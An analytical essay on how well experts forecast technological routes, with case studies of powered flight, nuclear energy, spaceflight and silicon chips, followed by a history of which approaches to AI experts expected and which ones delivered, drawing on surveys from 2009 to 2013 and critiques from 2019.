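The judges' leniency can affect scores even more than the wording does. Admirers of Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". A blogger who marked the same list much more strictly arrived at 7%. The Japanese panels were sometimes generous too. In 2009 they judged that technology imitating the brain's thought processes had been partly realised, eight years ahead of the forecast, and that people had partly succeeded in balancing the Earth's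 heat budget.

The success rate of Kott and Perconti's 81 forecasts depends on what counts as a success, even when the forecasts and judges stay the same. About 73% scored above a half. Counting scores of exactly a half as successes raises the figure to 81%, and it rises to 89% if a forecast only had to point towards a field where research was active and advancing. Kott and Perconti both worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has a use for long-term forecasts, so it isn't surprising that they stress the higher figures, but they report enough detail for readers to work out the lower one.

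The scores also depend on which forecasts were chosen. Kott and Perconti reasonably dropped statements that were too vague to judge, so their 0.76 describes only the clearer forecasts of the 1990s. They also included forecasts that contradicted each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one, so one of them was bound to be right. The blogger who marked Kurzweil down found that people with deep knowledge of their own field did much better than famous futurists, which seems to contradict Wise. But he chose those people from memory, and we tend to remember forecasters who were right.

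Reviewers score forecasts by checking each prediction on a list, so the scores leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and say that failing to foresee a technology is just as bad as predicting one that never arrives. Under their scoring, an author who described twenty weapons correctly but missed the one that decided the next war would still have a perfect record.

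## Four technologies and the routes predicted for them

A historian can find technologies that forecasters missed by starting with those that arrived and looking up what experts had said beforehand. Powered flight and nuclear energy came by routes that most experts had neglected. Rockets, by contrast, reached space much as their first theorists had proposed. Chips are still mostly made of silicon, although some engineers expected faster materials to replace it.

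### Powered flight

In the late nineteenth century, most engineers who studied flying machines soon concluded that the engine was the main obstacle. Octave Chanute, an engineer who built gliders, explained why in September 1901, introducing a lecture by Wilbur Wright to the Western Society of Engineers. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 steam engines were down to 10 pounds and petrol engines to about 12 to 15, so flight looked much closer.

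Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, had the most prestige of anyone working on the problem. In *Octave Chanute's Gliding Experiments*, Chanute quotes Langley's 1891 declaration that the time had come to take up such questions. In 1896 Langley's unpiloted steam-driven model flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. He then set out to build a version large enough to carry a man, and much of the work went into its engine. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* reports that his assistant, Charles Manly, took over a design that produced 6–8 horsepower and raised its output to 52 by March 1903. The engine weighed 120 pounds, or 2.3 pounds per horsepower, which was less than a fifth as much per horsepower as the petrol engines Chanute had described.

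Wilbur and Orville Wright, brothers who made bicycles in Ohio, tackled the problems in a different order. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) argued that engineers already had good enough wings and engines but lacked a way to balance and steer. His example was Hiram Maxim's 8,000-pound machine, which had lifted itself off the ground in the 1890s but which nobody could control. He said a bird balances so skillfully that people watching it don't notice, and think it only has to flap.

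Wright credited this insight to Otto Lilienthal, a German who made some 2,000 glides from hilltops, steering by shifting his weight, before he died in a crash in 1896. Wright calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, too little practice to cycle safely through a crowded city. Instead of shifting their weight, the brothers twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and rose. They tried this on a glider in 1900, partly by flying it as a kite, and found it much more effective. They glided for only about two minutes that year, but they had tested their controls before spending anything on an engine.

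Langley's team tried to launch the full-size machine, with Manly aboard, on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the Potomac River both times. The Wrights flew nine days after the second attempt.

Historians still disagree about why Langley failed. *Manned Flight Attempts* points to the enlargement of his model. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft gives it four times the wing area but about eight times the weight, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. An airframe that suited a 24-pound model ran into severe structural problems at over 600 pounds. Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* says instead that the machine caught on its launcher both times. If the launcher alone was to blame, Langley came closer to success than his reputation suggests. But his machine had no equivalent of the twisting wings, and Manly had never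 flown, so even after a clean launch the flight would probably have been short.

Experts disagreed about whether human flight was possible, although in the popular story they call it impossible while two unknown mechanics succeed. Lord Kelvin, the most famous physicist in Britain, wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any way of flying except ballooning. Langley believed in human flight, and Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says the Wrights took courage from the belief of a man of his standing. The brothers also published their method. The Western Society of Engineers printed Wilbur Wright's lecture in December 1901, and two magazines carried abstracts two months later. A second paper, Wright (1903), *Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight*, followed in August 1903.

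The winning route was therefore on the list, but most people gave it too little weight. The surprise was also fairly small, because the Wrights' aeroplane, like Langley's, had wings, a petrol engine and propellers. An expert who had predicted only "a winged machine with a light engine" would have been right. Specialists had about two years' warning counting from the printed lecture, or about twelve counting from Lilienthal's first glides in 1891. Yet Wilbur himself later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

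Langley, who had a large government grant, did not change his approach during those two years. Alexander expects AI companies to adopt any better method quickly, but in this case the best-funded group lost even though the better method was available in print.

### Nuclear energy

By 1904 physicists knew that radioactive atoms hold far more energy than any fuel, but not whether anyone could release it on demand. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows the debate over the next 35 years. Much of it concerned firing charged particles at nuclei. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by bombarding them with protons. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. With protons of one million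 electron volts, the process would use roughly six million times as much energy as it released.

Rutherford told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that hopes of getting power this way were "moonshine", and people now cite the remark as a classic expert blunder. His exact words are uncertain. The phrase "merest moonshine" comes from *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in the journal *Nature*, and seems to be the reporter's summary. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, he was talking only about present means and knowledge. A cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) does not include that qualification, and in a 1939 biography he also says that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy for commercial use.

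His reasoning about accelerators was sound in any case. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce plenty of them without using much energy. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them and nobody has to accelerate them.

Other experts ranged from hopeful to dismissive. Ernest Lawrence, who built accelerators in California, called the problem one of marksmanship and meant to keep trying. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Frédéric Joliot, in his Nobel lecture of 1935, expected researchers to produce explosive nuclear chain reactions. Experts who named a particular source of energy often named hydrogen. Francis Aston calculated in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive a large liner across the Atlantic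 and back. Engineers are still trying to build power stations that work on this principle.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Berlin, was in London when Rutherford spoke. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, says he was crossing a street when he thought of an element that would absorb one neutron and emit two. A large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard says he read about Rutherford's lecture in the newspapers, although Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him as coming from it. The date is also uncertain, because Szilard told the story in two ways, as Jardine points out in *A Point of View*. One version puts the idea on 12 September and the other in early October, after weeks of thought. Jardine finds October more plausible.

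Retellings also tend to leave out the next five years. Szilard knew how a chain reaction could work but not which element would sustain one. He first suspected beryllium because the published atomic masses implied that it should break apart, but the figure for helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the money. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that mentioned uranium and thorium among the possibilities. Later he became interested in indium, until his own experiments ruled it out. He had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw it.

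That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They estimated that the split released 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts in the most energetic chemical reactions. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, starting with Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, but they thought they were making new elements heavier than uranium.

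Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone in the public debate had speculated about splitting heavy elements, although the known atomic masses implied that this would release energy. The German chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that the uranium nuclei in Fermi's experiments might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. So although a few people had considered a chain reaction, nobody had considered uranium fission as a source of energy.

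A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes at least one more:

k = ν × f ≥ 1

Here ν is the number of neutrons that a fission emits, and f is the share of them that cause another fission. For uranium ν is about 2.5, so at least 40% of the neutrons have to cause another fission. Engineers could raise f by using purer materials and arranging them better, but they could not change ν. If ν had been 0.9, a working reactor would have been impossible even if every neutron had caused another fission.

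Experts could not have known ν before fission was discovered, and even afterward they guessed badly. Szilard recalls that Fermi put the chance of uranium emitting neutrons and sustaining a chain reaction at about 10%. Frisch at first thought that uranium deposits would not exist if a chain reaction were possible. Experiments in Paris and New York found the neutrons within three months, and Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The warning time, counted from the discovery of fission, was just under four years. Szilard had his idea nine years before the reactor, but specialists could hardly see a route that lacked its main ingredient and that Szilard himself had given up on.

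### Spaceflight

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a theory of spaceflight in 1903, the year the Wrights flew. He proposed a rocket that burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and he worked out how fast it could go:

v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

In Tsiolkovsky's equation, a rocket's final speed v depends on its exhaust speed u and on the ratio of its mass with fuel, m₀, to its mass without, m₁. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including the losses to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder has an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much full as empty. The ratio falls to about 23 for kerosene and liquid oxygen, with an exhaust speed of around 3 kilometres a second, and to about nine for hydrogen and oxygen. The equation therefore shows that gunpowder is hopeless and that liquid fuels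 might be enough.

Similar physics rules out the best-known alternative, a giant cannon. The one in Jules Verne's 1865 novel is 900 feet long and fires its passengers at the Moon. Reaching about 11 kilometres a second in that distance would kill them, because it requires an acceleration more than 20,000 times that of gravity.

Few people read Tsiolkovsky's paper at the time, and there were hardly any experts in 1903, so we can't say that experts then expected liquid-fuelled rockets. Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Germany reached similar conclusions largely on their own, and by the late 1920s most people who worked on spaceflight agreed on liquid fuel. Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and it flew for two and a half seconds. The German V-2 made its first successful flight in 1942, and the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957.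 Specialists had 31 years' warning counting from Goddard's launch, or 15 counting from the V-2's first successful flight.

Many outsiders doubted that anyone would travel to space. The usual example is Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who called space travel "utter bilge" the year before Sputnik. According to press reports, he mainly meant that nobody would fund it and that astronomers could use the money better. He was wrong about budgets, which rocket theory can't predict. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, whom Badash and colleagues quote on nuclear energy, expected in 1924 that people would travel to the Moon before they could get energy from the atom. The first reactor came 27 years before the first Moon landing. Experts could be much surer of the route to space than of the route to nuclear energy and still be wrong about which would come first.

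Tsiolkovsky's predicted route was right only in broad terms. His 1903 design was a single-stage rocket that burned hydrogen, whereas Sputnik's rocket burned kerosene and dropped its boosters on the way up. He later worked out the advantages of using several stages. The Soviet government had paid for Sputnik's rocket mainly as a missile to carry a nuclear warhead.

### Computer chips

Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least a decade. In the same article, he made a less famous forecast that silicon was "likely to remain the basic material". He expected gallium arsenide to be important in microwave circuits, but thought silicon would dominate elsewhere because it was cheap and engineers had already developed a lot of technology around it and its oxide.

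Many engineers later expected a faster technology to replace silicon. Electrons move about six times as easily in gallium arsenide as in silicon. Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance when very cold and can switch extremely fast. IBM worked on them for over a decade but gave up on a superconducting computer in 1983, partly because silicon was catching up. In the 1980s the Japanese government funded both approaches. Seymour Cray, the leading designer of supercomputers, built his new company's computer with gallium arsenide. He placed one machine with a customer, in 1993, and the company went bankrupt two years later.

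Unlike gallium arsenide, silicon forms a surface layer of oxide that insulates very well. It also breaks less easily, so manufacturers could use larger wafers. Silicon chips kept improving too, so a challenger had to compete with the chips that would exist by the time it was ready. If silicon chips double in performance every two years, a sixfold lead lasts only about five years, less than it usually takes to bring a new material into mass production.

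Gallium arsenide and superconducting circuits failed to replace ordinary processors, but both found other uses. Gallium arsenide became important in the radio circuits of mobile phones, much as Moore had expected, and some quantum computers use superconducting circuits. Silicon won, but a prediction that manufacturers would keep making silicon chips the same way would have been wrong within a few years. They changed the type of transistor, replaced aluminium wiring with copper, and eventually gave up the plain oxide that had been one of silicon's main attractions.

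| Technology | What leading experts expected, and how firmly | Was the winning route listed? | Why it won | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | A lighter engine would make it possible; Langley was confident, while Kelvin doubted any winged machine | Yes, in print | The Wrights learned to control a glider before adding an engine | 2 years from Wright's printed lecture; 12 from Lilienthal's first glides |
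| Nuclear energy | No useful power from accelerators; most were fairly firm, a few hopeful | The chain reaction, by a few people; uranium fission, no | Fission emits enough neutrons to cause more fission | Just under 4 years |
| Spaceflight | Liquid-fuelled rockets; specialists were fairly firm by the late 1920s | Yes, from 1903 | Fast exhaust made orbit possible with a rocket that people could build | 31 years from Goddard's launch; 15 from the V-2 |
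| Computer chips | Moore expected silicon to last; many later expected a faster material | Yes, already in use | Silicon improved faster than its rivals could mature | None needed |

### Why famous surprises can't give a base rate

The table can't provide a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. Two of its four technologies surprised most experts, but that doesn't mean half of all technologies do, because the table was put together to compare two surprises with two successes. A longer list of well-known stories would have the same problem, because people are more likely to retell surprises. They retell the story of Szilard at the traffic light because Rutherford had just dismissed the idea, but there is no such story about an engineer who correctly predicted in 1965 that silicon would last.

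Suppose that a share *q* of technologies arrive by an unexpected route, and that people are *r* times as likely to retell a surprise as a success. The share of surprises among the famous stories is then

qr / (qr + 1 − q)

| True share of surprises | How much likelier people are to retell a surprise | Share of surprises among famous stories |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 times | 67% |
| 10% | 20 times | 69% |
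| 30% | 5 times | 68% |

If about two thirds of the famous stories were surprises, we still could not tell whether the true share of surprises was 2% or 30%, because nobody knows *r*.

Outsiders who failed are also forgotten. In January 1933 Arno Brasch of the University of Berlin was optimistic about splitting atoms with lightning, which he and a colleague had captured on a Swiss mountain. The next day a newspaper ran a headline, based on remarks by the president of MIT, saying that science was ready to harness a "vast force". Both claims were bolder than Rutherford's, and accelerators never produced useful power. Anyone who collected only stories like these would conclude that experts believe in new routes too readily.

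Writers with an argument to make may also choose and trim the stories. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of AI, goes straight from Szilard's 1933 idea to Fermi's "10 percent". Fermi gave that figure in 1939, about uranium. Omitting the years in between makes him seem to dismiss a finished idea, when he was guessing at a number nobody had measured.

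Knowing an outcome changes how likely it seems to have been. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, who also worked on the fault-tree study, gave people an account of a little-known war. Those he told how it ended judged that ending considerably more likely than the others did. Physicists reacted similarly to fission. When Frisch told Bohr about it, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it. But when Robert Oppenheimer first heard the news in California, he "proved" that fission was impossible, then changed his mind a few hours later when he saw the evidence. Remembering only one of these reactions makes fission look either obvious or unthinkable in advance, when in fact hardly anyone had considered it before December 1938.

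The number of surprises also depends on how narrowly we describe each route. If we describe the predicted route to flight as "wings and a light engine", it succeeded, and only one of the four cases is a surprise. If a prediction must also be right about the fuel, the stages and the type of transistor, all four are surprises. The scored collections of forecasts have this problem too, but their reviewers didn't choose forecasts because they made good stories.

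### What makes a route predictable

The cases help show why some routes were easier to predict than others. The route to spaceflight was easier to predict because the theory was settled. Newton's laws gave the speed a rocket needed to reach orbit, and Tsiolkovsky's equation gave the speed it could reach with a given fuel. Engineers still had decades of difficult work ahead, but they could be fairly sure that no unknown law of nature would stop them.

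Chips instead improved steadily and measurably. Nobody could have proved in 1965 that silicon would still be in use sixty years later, but each new generation of chips was evidence that the next was possible and brought in money to pay for it.

Engines also became steadily lighter, from 60 pounds per horsepower to about 10 in fifteen years and to 2.3 in Langley's machine. The trend correctly indicated that engines would become light enough, but it drew attention away from control, which had become the harder problem and which nobody had a similar way to measure. A trend is good evidence about a route only if it measures what holds the technology back.

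Nuclear energy depended on whether some element would emit enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists had a good theory of how much energy nuclei contain and were making steady progress with accelerators, but they could not learn this from either. Even Szilard, who knew exactly what he was looking for, had no good way to estimate his chances of finding such an element until Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission.

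Epoch's index and METR's time horizons for AI have risen for years, and large investments follow the results, as they did with chips. Silicon's history also suggests that the present route to advanced AI could last if developers change one part after another while rivals try to catch up with a technology that keeps improving.

AI has no theory comparable to the one behind rockets. Scaling laws somewhat resemble Tsiolkovsky's equation, since they relate the resources used in training to the model's loss. But Tsiolkovsky knew the speed a rocket had to reach, whereas nobody knows how low a model's loss has to be for AGI, or whether any loss would be low enough. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but studying it may not reveal how to build one. Birds proved that flight was possible, yet people who watched them still missed the importance of balance.

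So the present route may resemble silicon in 1965 or Langley's engine in 1901, and we can't tell which from the trends alone. LeCun and Byrnes in effect think that current tests measure the equivalent of Langley's engine but not the equivalent of control. Their case would be stronger if LLMs had stayed flat for years on a measure of the missing ability while their other scores rose. The ARC-AGI-3 games looked like such a measure for a few months in 2026, until GPT-6 Astra did well at them. A test of continual learning may be a better candidate, but it would have to run for months.

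The resemblance to nuclear energy is harder to judge. A pile of uranium just below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction produces almost nothing useful, whereas LLMs already do a great deal of useful work, so AI as a whole doesn't seem to depend on one discovery. But Byrnes thinks general intelligence has a simple core that nobody has found, and if he is right, rising scores on the present route are no better a guide than accelerator voltages were in 1937. The decisive result might already exist without anyone having recognised it. Fermi's group split uranium without realising it, because they were looking for something else, and it took four years for anyone to recognise what they had done.

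## Which routes to AI were expected, and which one delivered

Today's best AI systems are built on neural networks, which were among the first proposals for an intelligent machine. For about fifty years, however, most experts expected a different approach to succeed.

Learning machines were among the earliest proposed routes to AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. Five years later, the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed seven topics to study, including "neuron nets".

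### Rules and perceptrons

Most of the money and talent went to symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that could prove 38 of 52 theorems from a famous book on logic. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Backing symbolic AI was reasonable at the time because its programs did things that looked like thinking, and people could read every step.

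The main rival was the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold. It adjusts the weights after each mistake. Rosenblatt and his backers in the US Navy expected a lot from it, and the New York Times reported hopes of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

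Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at MIT, proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that simple perceptrons can't do some easy tasks. The best-known example is a machine that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The machine has to output 1 for each input alone, so

w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ

The machine also has to output 0 when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative, which means 2θ is at least θ. Since w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, the machine wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on, and no amount of training can fix this.

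A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third outputs 1 if the first unit is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert knew that larger networks could do this. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the theory to many layers would be "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. Many readers later remembered this judgment as part of the proof.

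*Perceptrons* probably did some damage to neural network research, which it is popularly said to have killed, but the field had a more basic problem. Nobody had a good way to train a network's inner layers. The solution was backpropagation, which starts from the error in the output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. Engineers had used much the same calculation in the early 1960s, before *Perceptrons* came out, to plan the paths of rockets and aircraft. Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.

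### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. They would run on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine deduces what follows. The ministry spent about 54 billion yen and hoped for machines that could translate, hold a conversation and give expert advice.

Many leading experts agreed with the choice of route. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, co-wrote a book in 1983 warning that the United States could fall behind. Britain and the United States started their own large computing programmes, partly in response. Prominent AI researchers in Tokyo, London and Washington would probably have given a government the same advice about which method to fund.

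By 1992 the Japanese engineers had built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but the machines couldn't converse or translate well. Ordinary processors had also become so much faster and cheaper that few people wanted special ones, which is the same reason silicon's rivals failed. Computers can now translate and converse, but they learned to do so about thirty years late and by a different method, much as Japanese cars came to navigate without the gyrocompass.

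A small group around Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio expected neural networks to win. LeCun had a network reading handwritten digits in 1989, and by the late 1990s American banks were using his networks to read cheques. But most machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods, which had clearer mathematics and often worked as well on the small datasets of the time.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

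Fei-Fei Li thought AI researchers lacked data rather than clever algorithms. Her team collected millions of labelled photographs, called the collection ImageNet, and from 2010 ran a yearly contest with part of it. Each program learned from 1.2 million pictures, then had five guesses at which of a thousand categories each new picture belonged to.

The winning entries in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests had error rates of about 28% and 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network with an error rate of about 15%, while the runner-up's was still 26%. Their design descended from LeCun's 1989 network. They added some useful tricks, but the largest changes were Li's data and the use of two gaming graphics cards, which trained the network in under a week. Hans Moravec had long argued that AI was held back by a lack of computing power, and here he was largely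 right.

Within two years, nearly every entrant was using deep neural networks. This supports Scott Alexander's view that researchers quickly adopt a method once it clearly works, even if they have ignored it for decades. It also suggests that the delay comes before anyone has a result that sceptics can't dismiss.

### From games to text

Neural networks had become the leading approach, but researchers still had to choose what to train them on. DeepMind's founders bet on games, where a program can practise endlessly and a score measures how well it is doing. In 2013 their network learned to play several Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, about ten years earlier than many experts expected.

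OpenAI made a similar bet at first. Its published goals in 2016 included a household robot, a single agent that could play many games, and an agent that understood language. In 2019 its system for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions, but it could do nothing else. OpenAI had hoped that skill at games would broaden into general ability, but it mostly didn't.

Text prediction looked less ambitious. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though they hadn't trained the network to do this. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018. By 2020 GPT-3 could attempt a new task from a few examples, and more people began to think that larger versions might lead to AGI.

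Had anyone expected this earlier? A few people had, for a reason that comes from the theory of data compression. If a program gives the correct next word a probability p, it can store that word in about

−log₂ p

bits. That is one bit for a word it gave a 50% chance and nearly seven for a word it gave 1%. A program that predicts text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, argued that compressing human knowledge very well would take intelligence, and in 2006 he offered a prize of up to €50,000 for shrinking part of Wikipedia.

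Hutter named text prediction as a path to AI fourteen years before GPT-3, but he didn't predict how people would do it. His contest limited programs' memory and running time, which ruled out the huge networks that eventually made text prediction powerful.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario came much closer to what happened, though he wrote it after GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander claims that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge.

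### Polls taken around the turning point

A few polls from 2009 to 2013 show what people who thought about AGI expected before the outcome was clear. A survey of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference found strong support for designs that combined several methods.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, report an informal poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011. They asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to a human brain, and 32 people answered. Eight expected a machine extremely close to biology, such as a copied brain, twelve expected one substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected a completely artificial one.

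With so few answers, the result is statistically indistinguishable from an even three-way split. It's also hard to say which group has been closest to right. An LLM's network is loosely modelled on neurons, but it learns by predicting the next word in text from the internet, which is not how children learn to speak. The eight who expected something like a copied brain look furthest from what has happened so far.

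The participants' other answers show how seriously they took brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also asked them to name a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away. About a third of the two dozen answers mentioned emulating a brain, usually that of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. A couple of people mentioned the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. One person wrote "An AI that is a human level AI researcher", which is close to the turning point in AI 2027.

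The larger poll ran from November 2012, about a month after the ImageNet result, to May 2013, before it was clear how far neural networks would go. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and the last was the hundred most-cited AI researchers. In all, 170 of 549 people replied.

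| Approach | Share who ticked it | Part in today's LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Small |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Small |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Mostly indirect |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| Methods "currently completely unknown" | 32.5% | The transformer, arguably |
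| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% | Mainly as tools |

Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked. The percentages for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average person ticked nearly five. Even so, about 60% didn't count neural networks among the most promising approaches. The 39.6% for neural networks is the share of respondents who ticked them, not the probability that they would win.

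LLMs need neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets. The published percentages don't show how many respondents ticked all three. The share could be anywhere from 0% to 35.5%, and even those respondents may not have had a single system in mind. The list also left out text prediction, reinforcement learning and machine learning in general. One respondent complained that machine learning was missing in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of participants' remarks.

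Some odd answers suggest that labels mattered a great deal. Only 4.1% ticked robotics, while 34.9% ticked embodied systems, of which robots are the most obvious example. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said the chance of building such a machine would never reach 50%. Perhaps some of the 30 meant that no single method would be enough.

Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on the list, which they called an eclectic mix. They included it partly to make people think about what was involved before giving dates, but they found no relevant link between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave. For example, people who thought an AI would need a body didn't expect it later than others did. This could mean that the route hardly matters for the date, or that people chose their dates without thinking much about the route.

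The groups surveyed mostly agreed about approaches, except on brain emulation. Among respondents at an AGI conference, 46% selected it, compared with none of the 29 most-cited researchers who replied. About two thirds of the people who selected emulation were at that conference. So far the most-cited researchers have been right, though emulation could still succeed later.

The 32.5% who ticked "currently completely unknown" were also partly right, since the transformer didn't exist in 2013 and has contributed a lot. But it is a new design for a neural network, which makes it a small surprise compared with an entirely new approach. One anonymous respondent came very close, writing that only automatic learning was promising and that it would mature through "new, presently unknown, methods". The respondent expected this to take many decades.

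Another respondent, Benjamin Kuipers, thought the "unknown unknowns" were the most important consideration, but he was worried about obstacles. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics on a mechanical footing, and by 1935 Kurt Gödel had shown that this was impossible. Kuipers thought a barrier to AI could appear just as unexpectedly, though he didn't think Gödel's theorem itself was one. The next surprise might be a reason the leading method fails, with no replacement ready.

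The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that symbolic AI would fail, and he was largely right. He refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, telling them it showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI", but he didn't see that a better route than symbolic AI was already working.

### Bostrom's list of 2014

Nick Bostrom, who ran the Oxford institute behind both polls, published his own list in The Conversation in 2014. He named these possible routes:

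- borrowing some of the brain's basic principles without copying its details
- working out intelligence mathematically from first principles
- using brute computing force, for example to imitate evolution
- scanning and copying a brain
- first making people more intelligent, through genetic engineering and better institutions, so that they could build AI sooner

He said that several of these should get there eventually, but that nobody knew which would be first.

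LLMs don't fit neatly under any of the expected routes, but they come closest to a mix of principles borrowed from the brain and brute force. Bostrom described the brain as a neural network that learns partly by reinforcement, and he suggested that only a few more principles might be missing. He also wrote that massive hardware could to some extent make up for a lack of mathematical insight. That is roughly what happened, though he didn't mention training on text.

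Bostrom's list predicted the consequences of a route better than its details. He hoped for the mathematical route because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He disliked the brain-inspired and brute-force routes because they could succeed without that understanding. Developers have since built very capable systems whose inner workings they understand poorly, so the type of route he worried about is ahead.

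### The objections of 2019

By 2019 deep learning was the leading method, and experts were arguing about how far it could go. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, collects the published arguments that deep learning would not reach human-level AI. The group defined current methods as techniques already known, with no "qualitatively new ideas". It left out replies to the arguments and didn't say which ones it believed. Almost everything in today's LLMs builds on techniques known in 2019, so the list is a fair test of the present route.

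**Combining familiar parts.** In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught neural networks commands such as "walk twice" and "run left", but taught them "jump" only by itself. A person could immediately follow "jump twice", whereas the best network got about 1% of such commands right. This looked like a deep fault, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had predicted something like it in 1988. But in 2022 researchers at Google gave an existing language model 14 examples and had it break each command into parts. It got at least 99% right on every version of the test. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has fared badly, at least as a claim about what networks can't do, though critics can still say that networks need far more training than people to learn this.

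**Common sense.** Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2015 that machines lacked the everyday knowledge needed to understand language. A popular test of this, the Winograd Schema Challenge, used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asked what was too big. By 2020, language models answered about 90% of these questions correctly, and Marcus and Davis later co-wrote a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They didn't accept that passing the test amounted to common sense, but a forecaster who had relied on their argument in 2019 would have been badly surprised by ChatGPT.

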